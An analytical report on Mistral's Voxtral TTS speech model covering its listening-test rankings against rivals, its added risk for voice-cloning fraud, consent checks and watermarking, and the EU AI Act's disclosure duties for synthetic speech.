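The figures for 26 August come from Pinggy's company blog post *Best Open Source Self-Hosted Text-to-Speech Models in 2026* (2026), which quotes the arena. Voxtral TTS's rating hardly changed over the summer, since movements of about ten points are within its margin of error. The model fell to fourth place because a new open-weight model, Breeze TTS 2, entered at 1,215, ahead of ElevenLabs v3.

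The top score kept rising. By late November, Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus led with 1,349, according to Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*. If Voxtral TTS was still at 1,082, listeners would be expected to choose it over the leader about 18% of the time, down from 31% in June.

### What the gaps mean

The early-August version of the *Speech Arena Leaderboard* is best for comparing models because it lists all 92 with their margins of error. The win rates below are calculated from its ratings with the formula above. Voxtral TTS had 1,070 points.

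| Opponent | Rating | Voxtral's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simba 3.2, from Speechify (first place) | 1,229 | 29% |
| ElevenLabs v3 | 1,173 | 36% |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | 1,123 | 42% |
| Step Audio EditX | 1,108 | 45% |
| OpenAI TTS-1 | 1,083 | 48% |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 1,081 | 48% |
| Kokoro | 1,055 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS, December 2025 version | 1,037 | 55% |
| Chatterbox | 1,012 | 58% |

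Voxtral TTS and Kokoro were 15 points apart, with margins of error of ±14 and ±11 points respectively. If the two errors are independent, the margin for the gap is √(14² + 11²) ≈ 18 points. That is larger than the gap itself, so the two models may be equally good. Kokoro was much cheaper, at about $0.70 per million characters from a hosting company, compared with $16 for Voxtral TTS.

Listeners clearly preferred ElevenLabs v3, which led Voxtral TTS by 103 points, plus or minus about 18. At that gap, Voxtral TTS would be expected to win 33% to 38% of comparisons between the two.

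The near-tie with OpenAI's TTS-1, which dates from November 2023 and cost $15 per million characters, is harder to excuse. Simba 3.2, the leader, cost $10. Mistral had promoted Voxtral TTS as "frontier" quality, but it was well behind the best models for English speech in a stock voice. On these ratings, a customer who wanted that kind of speech and didn't care about running the model themselves had little reason to choose Voxtral TTS by August.

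### Why Mistral's results look so different

In Mistral's test with preset voices, when the emotion had to come from the text, Voxtral TTS won 58.3% of comparisons against Flash v2.5, 55.4% against v3 and 37.1% against Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS. The arena's ratings imply win rates of 48%, 36% and 55%, which reverses all three results, although the 48% against Flash v2.5 is too close to even to count as a loss.

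Part of the difference comes from ties, which Mistral left out, while the arena makes listeners choose. In the earlier example of 100 comparisons with 41 wins, 19 losses and 40 ties, Mistral's method gives a win rate of 68%. If listeners had to guess in the 40 ties, Voxtral TTS would win about 20 of them, which would lower its win rate to 61%. Forced choices therefore pull win rates towards 50%, but they can't move a win rate from above 50% to below it.

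The prompts probably matter more. Six out of seven Mistral prompts called for a particular emotion, whereas many of the arena's are text that a support agent or an assistant would read. Gemini's results fit this explanation. It easily won Mistral's test of emotional speech, but it did no better than average in Girard and colleagues' study of customer-service calls and was 59th in the arena. Hume, a voice-AI company, found a similar pattern in a much larger collection of 785,000 human ratings of text-to-speech, which it sorted into eight groups of abilities. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), no system was in the top five in all eight.

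The two tests also differed in voices, listeners and language. Mistral matched four of its own voices, one of them French, with competitors' voices, while Artificial Analysis picked prominent voices from every provider. Girard and colleagues found that voices within a system can differ almost as much as the systems do, so the choice of voices alone could change a rating substantially. Mistral used three annotators per language. The arena's main ranking covers only English, so it leaves out the languages in which Mistral reported its largest wins.

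Finally, Mistral may have tested older model versions than the arena, which lists a v3 released in February 2026 and a Gemini model from December 2025. This could explain why Voxtral did worse against v3 in the arena, but not why it did better against Gemini, unless Google's update made its model less popular with listeners.

For English stock voices, the arena is the better guide. Artificial Analysis takes no payment from providers for favourable results, and the August rating draws on 1,736 appearances against many opponents. That rating is compatible with the 68.4% that Mistral reported for cloned voices, because the main ranking doesn't test Voxtral TTS's cloning.

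### When every model clones the same voices

The second ranking, the Controlled Voice Arena, comes closer to that. For English, Artificial Analysis recorded eight professional speakers, two women and two men each from America and Britain. Every model clones the same eight voices, and listeners compare two clips in the same voice, so a model can't win just because its provider hired a pleasant speaker. Models that accept a long reference recording get the full recording, and the others typically get 5 to 15 seconds.

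Voxtral TTS does much better in this ranking. In late August it was first among the open-weight models with 1,010 points, according to Pinggy, followed by Breeze TTS 2 with 1,002 and Fish Audio S2 Pro with 1,000. An eight-point lead gives an expected win rate of 51%, so the three are practically level. Artificial Analysis calculates the ratings in its two rankings separately, so only gaps within the same ranking are meaningful.

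In the main ranking, Breeze TTS 2 was 133 points ahead of Voxtral TTS and would have won 68% of votes between them, but its lead disappeared when both models cloned the same speakers. Pinggy concludes that Breeze has outstanding built-in voices and only average cloning. The reverse could be true of Voxtral TTS, whose preset voices may be lowering its score in the main ranking.

Pinggy goes further and calls Voxtral TTS the best open-weight model for voice cloning. The narrow lead is one reason to doubt this. Another is that arena voters choose the clip that sounds more natural. Artificial Analysis' description of a vote mentions the two clips but not the original recording, so voters apparently can't judge how close either clip is to the real speaker. Likeness therefore counts only as far as it affects how good a clip sounds, and a model that made every voice slightly smoother than the original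 might do well.

The second problem is that Pinggy's article is a guide to models that people can run themselves, and nobody can clone a voice with the public download of Voxtral TTS. The version in the Controlled Voice Arena must have had the encoder, which in practice means Mistral's own service. For someone choosing a model to download, Voxtral TTS doesn't belong in this ranking. (The guide also states that Mistral publishes no word error rates or similarity scores, although Mistral's paper has both.)

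Closed models were further ahead. Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 led the controlled ranking in August with 1,120 points, which gives Voxtral TTS an expected win rate of 35% against it. By late September, Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS was first with 1,177, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*). Voxtral TTS's expected win rate against that model would be about 28% if its own rating had not changed.

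Artificial Analysis also runs controlled rankings in nine other languages, with native speakers judging one male and one female voice in each. Voxtral TTS supports six of these languages: Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic. The rankings could be the first independent check on Mistral's best results, such as its 87.8% win rate in Spanish, though they use no more voices per language than Mistral did.

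### What the open-weight rivals offer

Ratings don't cover licensing, so the table shows Pinggy's figures for late August alongside the license terms for each downloadable model.

| Model | Parameters | Main rating | Controlled rating | Commercial use | Clones voices after download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeze TTS 2 | 3 billion | 1,215 | 1,002 | No | Yes |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | about 4 billion | 1,125 | 1,000 | No | Yes |
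| Step Audio EditX | 3 billion | 1,102 | – | Yes | Yes |
| Voxtral TTS | 4 billion | 1,082 | 1,010 | No | No |
| Magpie-Multilingual, from Nvidia | 0.36 billion | 1,066 | – | Yes | No |
| Kokoro | 0.08 billion | 1,060 | – | Yes | No |
| Maya1 | 3 billion | 1,045 | – | Yes | No |
| Higgs Audio V3 | 4 billion | 1,042 | 958 | No | Yes |
| Chatterbox | 0.5 billion | 1,020 | 927 | Yes | Yes |

Voxtral TTS is the only model in the table whose download neither allows commercial use nor clones voices. Step Audio EditX allows both and has a higher main rating, so it looks like the better choice for most people who want to run a model themselves for English speech. But StepFun designed it for clips of less than 30 seconds, and it supports only English, Japanese, Korean and several varieties of Chinese, so someone who needs Dutch or Arabic can't use it.

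Like Mistral, Nvidia removed voice cloning from its public model, Magpie, and says so plainly on the model card. Magpie has less than a tenth of Voxtral TTS's parameters, but their ratings differ by less than the margin of error, and Magpie's licence permits commercial use. Each model supports nine languages, six of which they share. For a company that wants a fixed voice on its own servers, Magpie offers most of what Mistral's download would have offered if its licence were less restrictive.

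The ranking also left out some open-weight rivals. The arena had not rated VoxCPM2, which did best of the synthetic voices in the Turkish test of speaker similarity, and the August leaderboard had no entry for CosyVoice. Voxtral TTS therefore ranked third only among the 15 open-weight models that Artificial Analysis had rated.

### Tests that use the downloaded files

Other rankings run the models on their own hardware. Eric Bezzam and colleagues (2026) introduced the *Open TTS Leaderboard* on Hugging Face on 30 September. It focuses on open-source models, multilingual speech and voice cloning. tts-bench, a smaller project, covers 99 models on two PCs with Nvidia gaming cards and a Mac with an M4 chip. It measures speed, memory use, predicted naturalness (UTMOS), word errors and similarity to a cloned speaker, and collects blind votes. It keeps paid services on a separate board and never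 ranks them against local models.

That separation suits Voxtral TTS because its hosted and downloadable versions have different features. A leaderboard for local models could score the preset voices, but not how closely a cloned voice matches the original speaker.

Researchers who study voice cloning face the same obstacle. They can't use the public weights to compare Voxtral TTS with a newer model such as VoxCPM2 on a standard cloning test like SEED-TTS. They could copy the scores from Mistral's paper, but those would be comparable only if the researchers used the same speech recogniser and speaker-recognition network as Mistral.

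The better option is to pay for Mistral's API. The English part of SEED-TTS has 1,088 sentences, so even at a generous 100 characters each, the whole test would cost about $1.74. But a hosted model is a weaker baseline than a downloaded one, because Mistral can change it at any time, and a team that repeats the test a year later may get different results without knowing why.

No independent listening test seems to have measured how closely Voxtral TTS's cloned voices resemble the original speakers, which is the ability Mistral advertised most.

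## Impersonation and fraud: what the model adds to the risk

People treat a familiar voice as proof of who is speaking. Anyone who has posted a video, given a talk or recorded a voicemail greeting has probably made a few seconds of their voice available to strangers, who could use a cloning service to impersonate them in a call to their mother or accountant. Mistral advertises that Voxtral TTS needs only a three-second sample to capture a speaker's "tone, rhythm, and personality". But criminals were using cloned voices well before March 2026, so the risk this model adds depends on what it lets them do that they couldn't do already.

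### Relatives, executives and officials

In a "distress" scam, the caller sounds like a child or grandchild who is in trouble and needs money immediately. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, Arshad (2026) reported on one such case in October. A marketing professor cited in the article said that a familiar voice lowers people's defences and recommended that every family agree on a safe word.

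Companies more often face a false order from the boss. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people accused of stealing about $129 million this way between July 2024 and February 2026. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an employee would get an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. A phone or video call followed, in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes their face. The employee then spoke to a supposed lawyer, who told them where to send the money. Prosecutors say one defendant usually played the British lawyers, reading from a handwritten script. If the allegations are true, the cloned voice was only one part of the deception, and the email and the fake lawyer did not require AI.

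Criminals also impersonate politicians. In May 2025, the FBI warned of text messages and AI-generated voice messages that claimed to come from senior US officials, and said the campaign had begun in April. Its December 2025 alert, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, moved the start back to 2023. The senders targeted officials' relatives and acquaintances, among others, and asked for money, copies of passports, login codes or introductions to other people. *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease of AI* (Goldman, July 2025) covered the best-known target of such impersonation, the US secretary of state.

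### How much money people lose to cloned voices

No agency seems to publish a total for losses to cloned voices. The nearest figure is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers about a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and puts reported losses to distress scams in 2025 at just over $5 million. The FBI describes these as scams that use voice cloning, but some may not have, since a frightened parent on the phone can't easily tell a cloned voice from a sobbing stranger's.

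The FBI also counted every complaint that mentioned AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses with a reported link to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (false payment orders) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance scams, including distress scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
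| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All crimes | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment scams account for 71% of the $893 million. In these scams, criminals often use AI to write thousands of different chat messages or to make videos in which a celebrity seems to recommend a fund, so the total is not a measure of voice fraud.

But the count surely misses a lot of AI-assisted fraud. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists six victims from the indictment who lost $31.9 million in total, more than the FBI's figure for all AI-linked business email compromise in 2025. Some of those losses may fall in 2024 or early 2026, and one victim is British, but if the full $129 million were spread evenly over the 20 months, about $77 million would fall in 2025. Many victims evidently didn't report the crime to the center or didn't know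 that AI was involved. The FBI itself makes the second point about investment scams.

Figures for impersonation in general are much larger. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, counts impersonation by any method. According to the FTC (2026), people filed more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025 and lost $3.5 billion. Reports of government imposters rose by 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice. News articles about cloning sometimes quote the $3.5 billion, but it is very weak evidence of how often criminals clone voices. On the FBI's numbers, cloned voices account for a small part of impersonation losses, even if the true losses from cloning are several times what victims report.

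### Can people tell?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested separately whether a clone sounds like the right person and whether it sounds like a machine. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs' instant service, using each person's recordings of two short prompts.

For the first question, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some clips were synthetic. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) describes a larger version of this test, run in November 2026 with 1,290 listeners, the voices of 100 public figures and clones from Cartesia's Sonic 3. The table shows how often listeners answered "same person". Barrington and colleagues' figures are for the median listener, and Tang and Groh's are averages over all answers or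 pairs.

| What listeners heard | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh emphasise that listeners took the clone for a different person in 41% of answers. That is less reassuring given that listeners also rejected two genuine recordings of the same person 31% of the time, as the first row shows. Tang and Groh's recordings came from separate interviews and podcasts, and people sound different from one occasion to the next. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips for a single project, probably in the same room with the same microphone, which made the genuine pairs easy to match. In both studies, the clones received roughly five-sixths as many "same person" answers as a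 second real recording did.

Neither experiment resembles a call from a relative. In about 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener couldn't name the speaker. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better and might notice that something is off. But she also knows people sound strange when crying, and she may have only a few seconds to think. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger, and neither experiment tested it.

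For the second question, another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. About a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones. Longer clips and spontaneous speech were easier to judge. Age made no measurable difference among the listeners, who were 18 to 77, so the results don't support the common idea that only older people fall for cloned voices.

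*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviewed earlier experiments and found similar numbers, with many putting accuracy between 60% and 80% and native speakers of the language doing better. The lower results tend to get more attention. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (Lyu, 2025), published in December 2025, the deepfake researcher Siwei Lyu argued that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold", in the words of the headline. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* supports a weaker claim. Under some conditions its listeners couldn't tell clones from real voices, and they leaned towards calling clones human, but overall they didn't rate AI voices as more real than human ones.

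Practice doesn't reliably help either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but didn't make their answers more accurate. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted 73% of fakes. Hearing examples beforehand improved this only slightly.

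Detection rates on real phone calls would probably be lower than all of these, because the researchers had asked people to listen for fakes. Recognising a fake may also not be enough to protect people. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of telephone scams in which people often did what the caller wanted even after saying they were suspicious.

### Detection software and bank security

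Software could be used to detect cloned voices instead. Researchers measure such detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate when the detector is set so that the share of fakes it accepts equals the share of real speech it rejects. *VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight existing detectors on speech from recent systems, after the kind of processing audio ordinarily goes through online. The best had an equal error rate of 29%, and many were close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

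*Spooftral* (2026) reports a much better 4.25% with a detector built on Mistral's own Voxtral, the 2025 model that takes speech as input and answers in text. The two results aren't comparable, because the Spooftral detector was trained and tested on material from the same collection, ASVspoof5, while the eight others were tested on unfamiliar speech without any further training. A bank's detector would be in the same position as those eight whenever a new voice model came out.

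Even a detector with a 4.25% error rate is hard to use in practice. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 calls, ten of which use a cloned voice. The detector would catch nine or ten of the fakes, but it would also flag about 425 genuine customers. With a 29% error rate, it would flag about 2,900 genuine customers and miss about three of the fakes.

Some banks also verify customers by voice. Their software turns the caller's speech into an embedding and compares it with one from the customer's earlier recordings. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a leading verification model of this kind. The model accepted the wrong human speaker only 0.01% of the time, but it accepted a large share of clones from all three cloning systems tested. The clones' average similarity to the real speaker was above 0.55, close to the 0.6 to 0.8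 typical of two genuine recordings.

This is not surprising, since Mistral and other developers grade their clones with speaker-similarity scores, which are the same kind of measurement. A model that improves on these scores will tend to get better at passing voice checks too. Mistral used a different network, so its scores can't be compared with the 0.55. No one seems to have published a test of Voxtral TTS against a bank's system.

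Journalists have tried other clones on their own accounts. In the BBC's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, a reporter passed the voice check with an AI version of their own voice and reached a stage where the bank gives out account information. Santander replied that it had seen no fraud from voice ID, considered it safer than traditional security questions, and used it as only one of several checks. AlterNet's *'A tactic scammers are increasingly adopting'* retells a similar experiment by a Business Insider reporter, who used a synthetic voice to get the account balance but could not change the card's PIN or the email address. Both results suggest that a cloned voice can give a caller some access to an account, and that the damage depends on what else the bank asks for.

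### What the hosted model adds

Voxtral TTS could add most to the risk through Mistral's own service, which can clone voices. But *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a system from 2022 that could already clone a voice from a short recording. By July 2025, according to *De-AntiFake* (2025), attackers could easily get both commercial services and open-source models without special expertise.

Price was hardly an obstacle before Voxtral either. In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues report that the person who made the audio received $150 for it and used ElevenLabs, which offered cloning for as little as $5 a month. At Mistral's price, the call's 40 seconds of speech would cost less than a cent, but the saving is negligible for a criminal who hopes to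 take $3 million from a hospital.

The low price of Voxtral TTS could matter for mass calls with a different text for each person, since most recipients hang up. Ten thousand 40-second messages would have cost about $78 with Voxtral TTS at its release and about $540 with ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5. But a downloaded model such as Chatterbox would have generated them for the price of the electricity, so Mistral lowered the cost only for people who didn't want to run a model themselves.

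Speed matters if the fake voice has to hold a conversation. Voice conversion, in which a person speaks and software changes their voice into someone else's, can also do this without text-to-speech. The people charged in November allegedly imitated executives in live calls as early as 2024, although the news reports don't specify their method. Fast text-to-speech is more useful when a language model runs the whole call. Bhatti and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which such automated callers got sensitive information out of participants at substantial rates. Voxtral TTS would suit that purpose, but so would Flash v2.5, which has a similar response time, according to The Decoder.

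AI CERTs, a certification company that also publishes news, warned that multilingual cloning would let criminals work across borders. Voxtral TTS can make a French voice speak German with a French accent, which is what a French executive's German colleagues would expect to hear. However, Flash v2.5 and Chatterbox both cover far more languages than Voxtral TTS.

Mistral's model may still add to the risk in languages where cheap clones used to be unconvincing. In Mistral's listening tests, Voxtral's clones beat Flash's by a wide margin in Spanish and Hindi, but not clearly in French or Dutch. If those results hold up, the added risk is probably larger for Spanish and Hindi speakers than for Dutch speakers. This is inferred from listeners' preferences, which combined naturalness and likeness, and nobody has tested whether Voxtral's clones deceive more people.

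Mistral also has some control over how customers use the hosted service. Its terms forbid them to impersonate others or "clone voices without explicit consent", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Terms of Service*. The terms alone won't stop a criminal, but Mistral can close the account of anyone it catches breaking them.

### What the download adds

Because Mistral left out the encoder, a criminal who downloads the public version can't use it to sound like a particular relative, executive or official, unless one of the preset voices happens to sound similar.

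Mistral did not publish Voxtral's encoder, which limits what the company adds to the risk but doesn't make voice cloning much harder to get. Many other downloadable models can clone voices, including Breeze TTS 2 and Fish Audio S2 Pro, which listeners rated about level with Voxtral's hosted version. Publishing the encoder would have added one more good option to the several already available.

The weakness of this reasoning is that every developer can argue that its model adds little to what is already available. If they all publish on that basis, the tools keep getting better and cheaper, even though no single release seems to matter. Withholding the encoder is therefore more defensible than its small immediate benefit suggests, but withholding it offers only weak protection as long as competitors release theirs.

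Fraudsters can also use preset voices, since many frauds don't require a particular person's voice. Any calm, professional voice will do for a caller posing as a bank's security department or a tax office, because almost nobody knows what the staff there sound like. According to the FTC, people lost nearly $1 billion to business impersonators and about $920 million to government impersonators in 2025, together more than half of all imposter losses.

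Bhatti and colleagues had two stock voices from a commercial service, Play.ht, read the openings of four typical scam calls, and two Americans recorded the same texts. Each text had a calm and an urgent version, making 16 clips in all. The 22 listeners correctly classified only 37.5% of the clips as human or AI. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human, and five of the eight human clips for AI. Many said they relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into both sets of scripts.

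A score below 50% shows that a stock voice can pass for a person in a scam call. It doesn't mean that AI voices sound more human than people do. The test had only two human speakers, who were reading out somebody else's hesitations, so the result may largely reflect how stiff they sounded.

Voxtral's preset voices would be good enough for this kind of fraud, but they would be an odd choice because the much smaller Kokoro did about as well in the Speech Arena's ranking of English stock voices and runs on a phone. The non-commercial licence wouldn't deter a criminal, but an 8 GB download and the need for a large graphics card might. The public version appears to add almost no risk in English, though it could add somewhat more in languages that have few good free voices.

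### Who raised concerns about Voxtral TTS

Few critics raised safety concerns. Besides AI CERTs, The Machine Herald (2026) did so the day after the release, in an article written by Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. It pointed out that Mistral hadn't explained what safeguards the open-weight release had against unauthorised cloning. The question is fair, but it applies to Mistral's paid service rather than the open-weight release. Developers complained instead that the public model could do too little.

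There seems to be no documented case of fraud or impersonation with Voxtral TTS. That is only weak evidence that none has happened, because victims and police may never learn which software produced a voice. The reports on the $129 million case, for example, don't name any software.

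## Consent checks, watermarks and law for cloned voices

When a fraud involves a cloned voice, investigators can usually identify the software only if its developer kept records or marked the audio. A developer can also require customers to prove, before cloning a voice, that the speaker agreed. These safeguards, like much of the law on synthetic voices, apply very differently to Mistral's own service than to a computer running the downloaded weights.

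### What Mistral asks before it clones a voice

To save a cloned voice through Mistral's API, a customer sends a recording and a name for the voice. Mistral's terms ban impersonation and any voice cloning without explicit consent. The feature's documentation page, Mistral AI's *Voices*, repeats this ban, and using the feature counts as agreeing to it.

Mistral doesn't seem to ask customers for proof that a speaker consented to being cloned. Mistral AI's technical reference *Audio Voices* lists the details a customer can send with a new voice, such as languages, gender, age and a description, but it has no field for a statement of consent. The Mistral Studio website may ask for more when someone records a voice there, but anyone who wanted to avoid that could use the API instead.

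Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), in force from November 2025, banned impersonation as a form of fraud but didn't mention voices. By May 2026 the policy also banned using another person's voice "without their prior consent", according to ConductAtlas. The November version covered only Mistral's own platform and expressly excluded its open-source models, so people who download Voxtral TTS are bound only by the copyright licence and the law.

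Mistral AI's terms for companies that run its products on their own servers ban voice cloning without explicit consent, but Mistral can't monitor what happens on those machines. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) allow it to audit such a customer once a year, with ten business days' notice, so an audit is unlikely to catch a misused voice in time.

### Proof that the speaker agreed

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning products in March 2025. Its researchers could easily clone a voice from publicly available audio with four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo), because these companies had no technical check for consent. Descript and Resemble AI had made this harder. Mistral's API relies on the customer's word that the speaker has consented, as the first four did. The assessment is 21 months old, so some of the companies may have changed their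 checks, and nobody seems to have repeated it with Mistral included.

Some companies have stricter checks. OpenAI approves each customer and uses a set consent statement. ElevenLabs has the speaker read a displayed text for its slower professional clones, but not for instant ones. Its software then compares this recording with the one the customer wants to clone. A text that changes each time protects better than a fixed one, since nobody is likely to have an old recording of the speaker saying it.

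A good clone can pass the comparison, just as it can pass a bank's voice check. Requiring a spoken statement therefore mostly stops people who have a recording of someone else but no other cloning tool. They probably include many pranksters and jealous ex-partners, but few organised criminals. The check also shuts out people who have lost their voice to illness and want to recreate it from old recordings, unless the company makes exceptions by hand.

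### Blocked voices and account records

A service can also refuse to imitate particular people. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* bans customers from simulating politicians and government officials, even if those people consent. Mistral's documentation pages on voices list no such bans.

Enforcing a ban by software is harder than writing one. The verification model from the earlier test of bank-style voice checks accepted the wrong human speaker only 0.01% of the time. Suppose a service used it to compare every upload with the voices of 1,000 public figures. If the errors were independent, the share of innocent uploads that matched someone on the list would be

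1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%.

The service could set a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more real matches. No list would include the children and grandchildren whom scammers imitate in fake emergencies.

Account records can help trace misuse after it happens. Mistral AI requires accurate account and billing details and a valid payment method, and reserves the right to monitor use by automated means. The API stores a user ID and creation date with each saved voice, and keeps the original sample available for download. If the police brought Mistral a suspicious recording, the company could in principle search for the voice and find the account. Mistral can suspend or close an account that breaks its rules and report the matter to the authorities.

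This works less well when a customer reaches Mistral through another company. Opper's *Create Voice* describes a paid feature that clones voices with Voxtral TTS through Opper's interface, and says the reference audio "is not stored". Mistral would probably see only Opper's account, so investigators would need Opper's records as well.

### How an inaudible watermark works

A watermark is a faint signal in the audio that software can detect but people can't hear. In a simple version, the developer adds a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each audio sample, at perhaps 1% of the speech's typical strength. To check a recording, the detector multiplies each sample by the matching number in the pattern and adds up the results. In ordinary speech, the positive and negative products mostly cancel out. In marked speech, each number in the added pattern is also multiplied by itself, which always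 gives a positive result, so these small contributions build up.

If speech behaved like random noise, the detector's score for a marked recording would on average be

score ≈ *a* × √*n*

where *a* is the strength of the pattern relative to the speech and *n* is the number of samples. Unmarked recordings would score around 0, and only about 3 in 100,000 would score above 4. Suppose the detector reports a watermark whenever the score is above 4.

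| Marked recording | Samples | Average score | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds at full quality | 240,000 | 4.9 | 82% |
| 3 seconds at full quality | 72,000 | 2.7 | 9% |
| 10 seconds over an ordinary phone line | 80,000 | 2.8 | 12% |

A traditional phone line uses only 8,000 samples per second, a third of what Voxtral TTS produces, so two-thirds of the evidence of a watermark is lost before any further compression. A stronger watermark would survive better but might become audible.

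Modern watermarks do much better than this example. Their developers train one network to hide the signal and another to find it, exposing both to compression and noise. But when Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarks in 2025, none survived every kind of distortion they tried.

Software can look for signs of synthetic speech without a watermark, but the *VoxENES 2026* test found that it has trouble with speech from unfamiliar models. In the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the EU's voluntary code for AI companies, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) judged this kind of detection too immature to meet the legal requirements. The code therefore treats it as an optional addition to marking, and companies may share the results only with verified experts.

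### Whether Voxtral's speech carries a mark

Mistral doesn't seem to have said publicly whether its service marks the speech Voxtral TTS generates. Neither its documentation pages on voices nor *Voice*, its overview of its newer speech models, mentions a watermark or a detector. Other companies have been more open. Anthropic, for example, lists which of its language models support watermarking and explains who can access its detector.

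Mistral has signed the EU code, so there is some reason to expect its hosted service to mark audio. Signatories commit to attaching digitally signed metadata to each audio file and embedding an inaudible watermark in the sound. They must also offer a detection tool, generally free of charge. Mistral may have done all this without announcing it, but signing the code does not show that it has.

The metadata wouldn't help the victim of a phone scam, because it is stored in the file and not in the sound itself. Once someone plays the file into a call, only the watermark is left.

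Speech from the downloaded version probably carries no watermark. The codec's decoder produces the finished waveform, and none of Mistral's published generation steps adds a watermark. Mistral could have trained the decoder to leave a hidden signal, but its description of the training doesn't mention one. A bank or a journalist couldn't check for such a signal without a public detector.

### The duties in Article 50

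Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains most of the Act's rules on synthetic speech. It imposes different duties on providers, who develop an AI system and offer it to others or use it under their own name, and deployers, who use a system professionally. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets the article beside the European Commission's guidelines and the voluntary code. Three of the duties matter for Voxtral TTS:

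- Providers have to mark synthetic audio in a form that machines can read and make it detectable as AI-generated.
- Providers of systems that talk with people have to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Deployers who produce a deepfake have to disclose that it is artificial, at the latest when someone first hears it.

For this purpose, a deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated audio, video or imagery that resembles an existing person, object, place or event and would falsely seem authentic. According to Orrick, "existing" means "realistic" in the guidelines, so a preset voice that belongs to no real person might also count as a deepfake. Under the code, a company that publishes a cloned voice has to put a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning and repeat it at intervals in long recordings.

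Consent doesn't remove these duties. If a company clones its director's voice for an advertisement with the director's agreement, it still has to tell listeners. Translations must be marked too, including talks read out in another language in the speaker's own voice, which is one of the main uses Mistral advertised. The guidelines do exempt custom voices for people who need help to communicate, as long as the software doesn't change the meaning of what they want to say.

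The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). This included Voxtral TTS, which came out in March. The extension applied only to marking, so a company that published a deepfake in September still had to disclose it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

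Mistral deprecated the model on 31 October and recommends a newer one, according to its documentation page *Voxtral TTS*. Mistral's duties continue if customers can still generate speech with the old model. The code also requires companies that replace a detection tool to make sure the new one recognises previously marked content.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signatories of the part for providers include Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Resemble AI. ElevenLabs wasn't on the list in September. It has the same legal duties but would have to show in some other way that it meets them.

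### Open models under EU law

The AI Act exempts some open-source AI from other duties, but William Fry, an Irish law firm, notes that AI systems under free and open-source licences remain fully subject to Article 50. Voxtral's non-commercial licence might not count as open source in any case.

The harder question is whether a set of weights is a "system". According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission's final guidelines distinguish open-source systems, which are covered, from components such as models and software tools. The firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models. Mistral's download can't produce speech without separate software such as vLLM, so it looks more like a component. If so, the duty to mark falls on whoever turns the weights into a working product and offers it in the EU.

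In the code, Bontcheva and colleagues encourage model developers to build watermarking into their models, which would help everyone who uses them later, but they don't require it. Mistral could therefore probably follow the code and still publish weights that produce unmarked speech.

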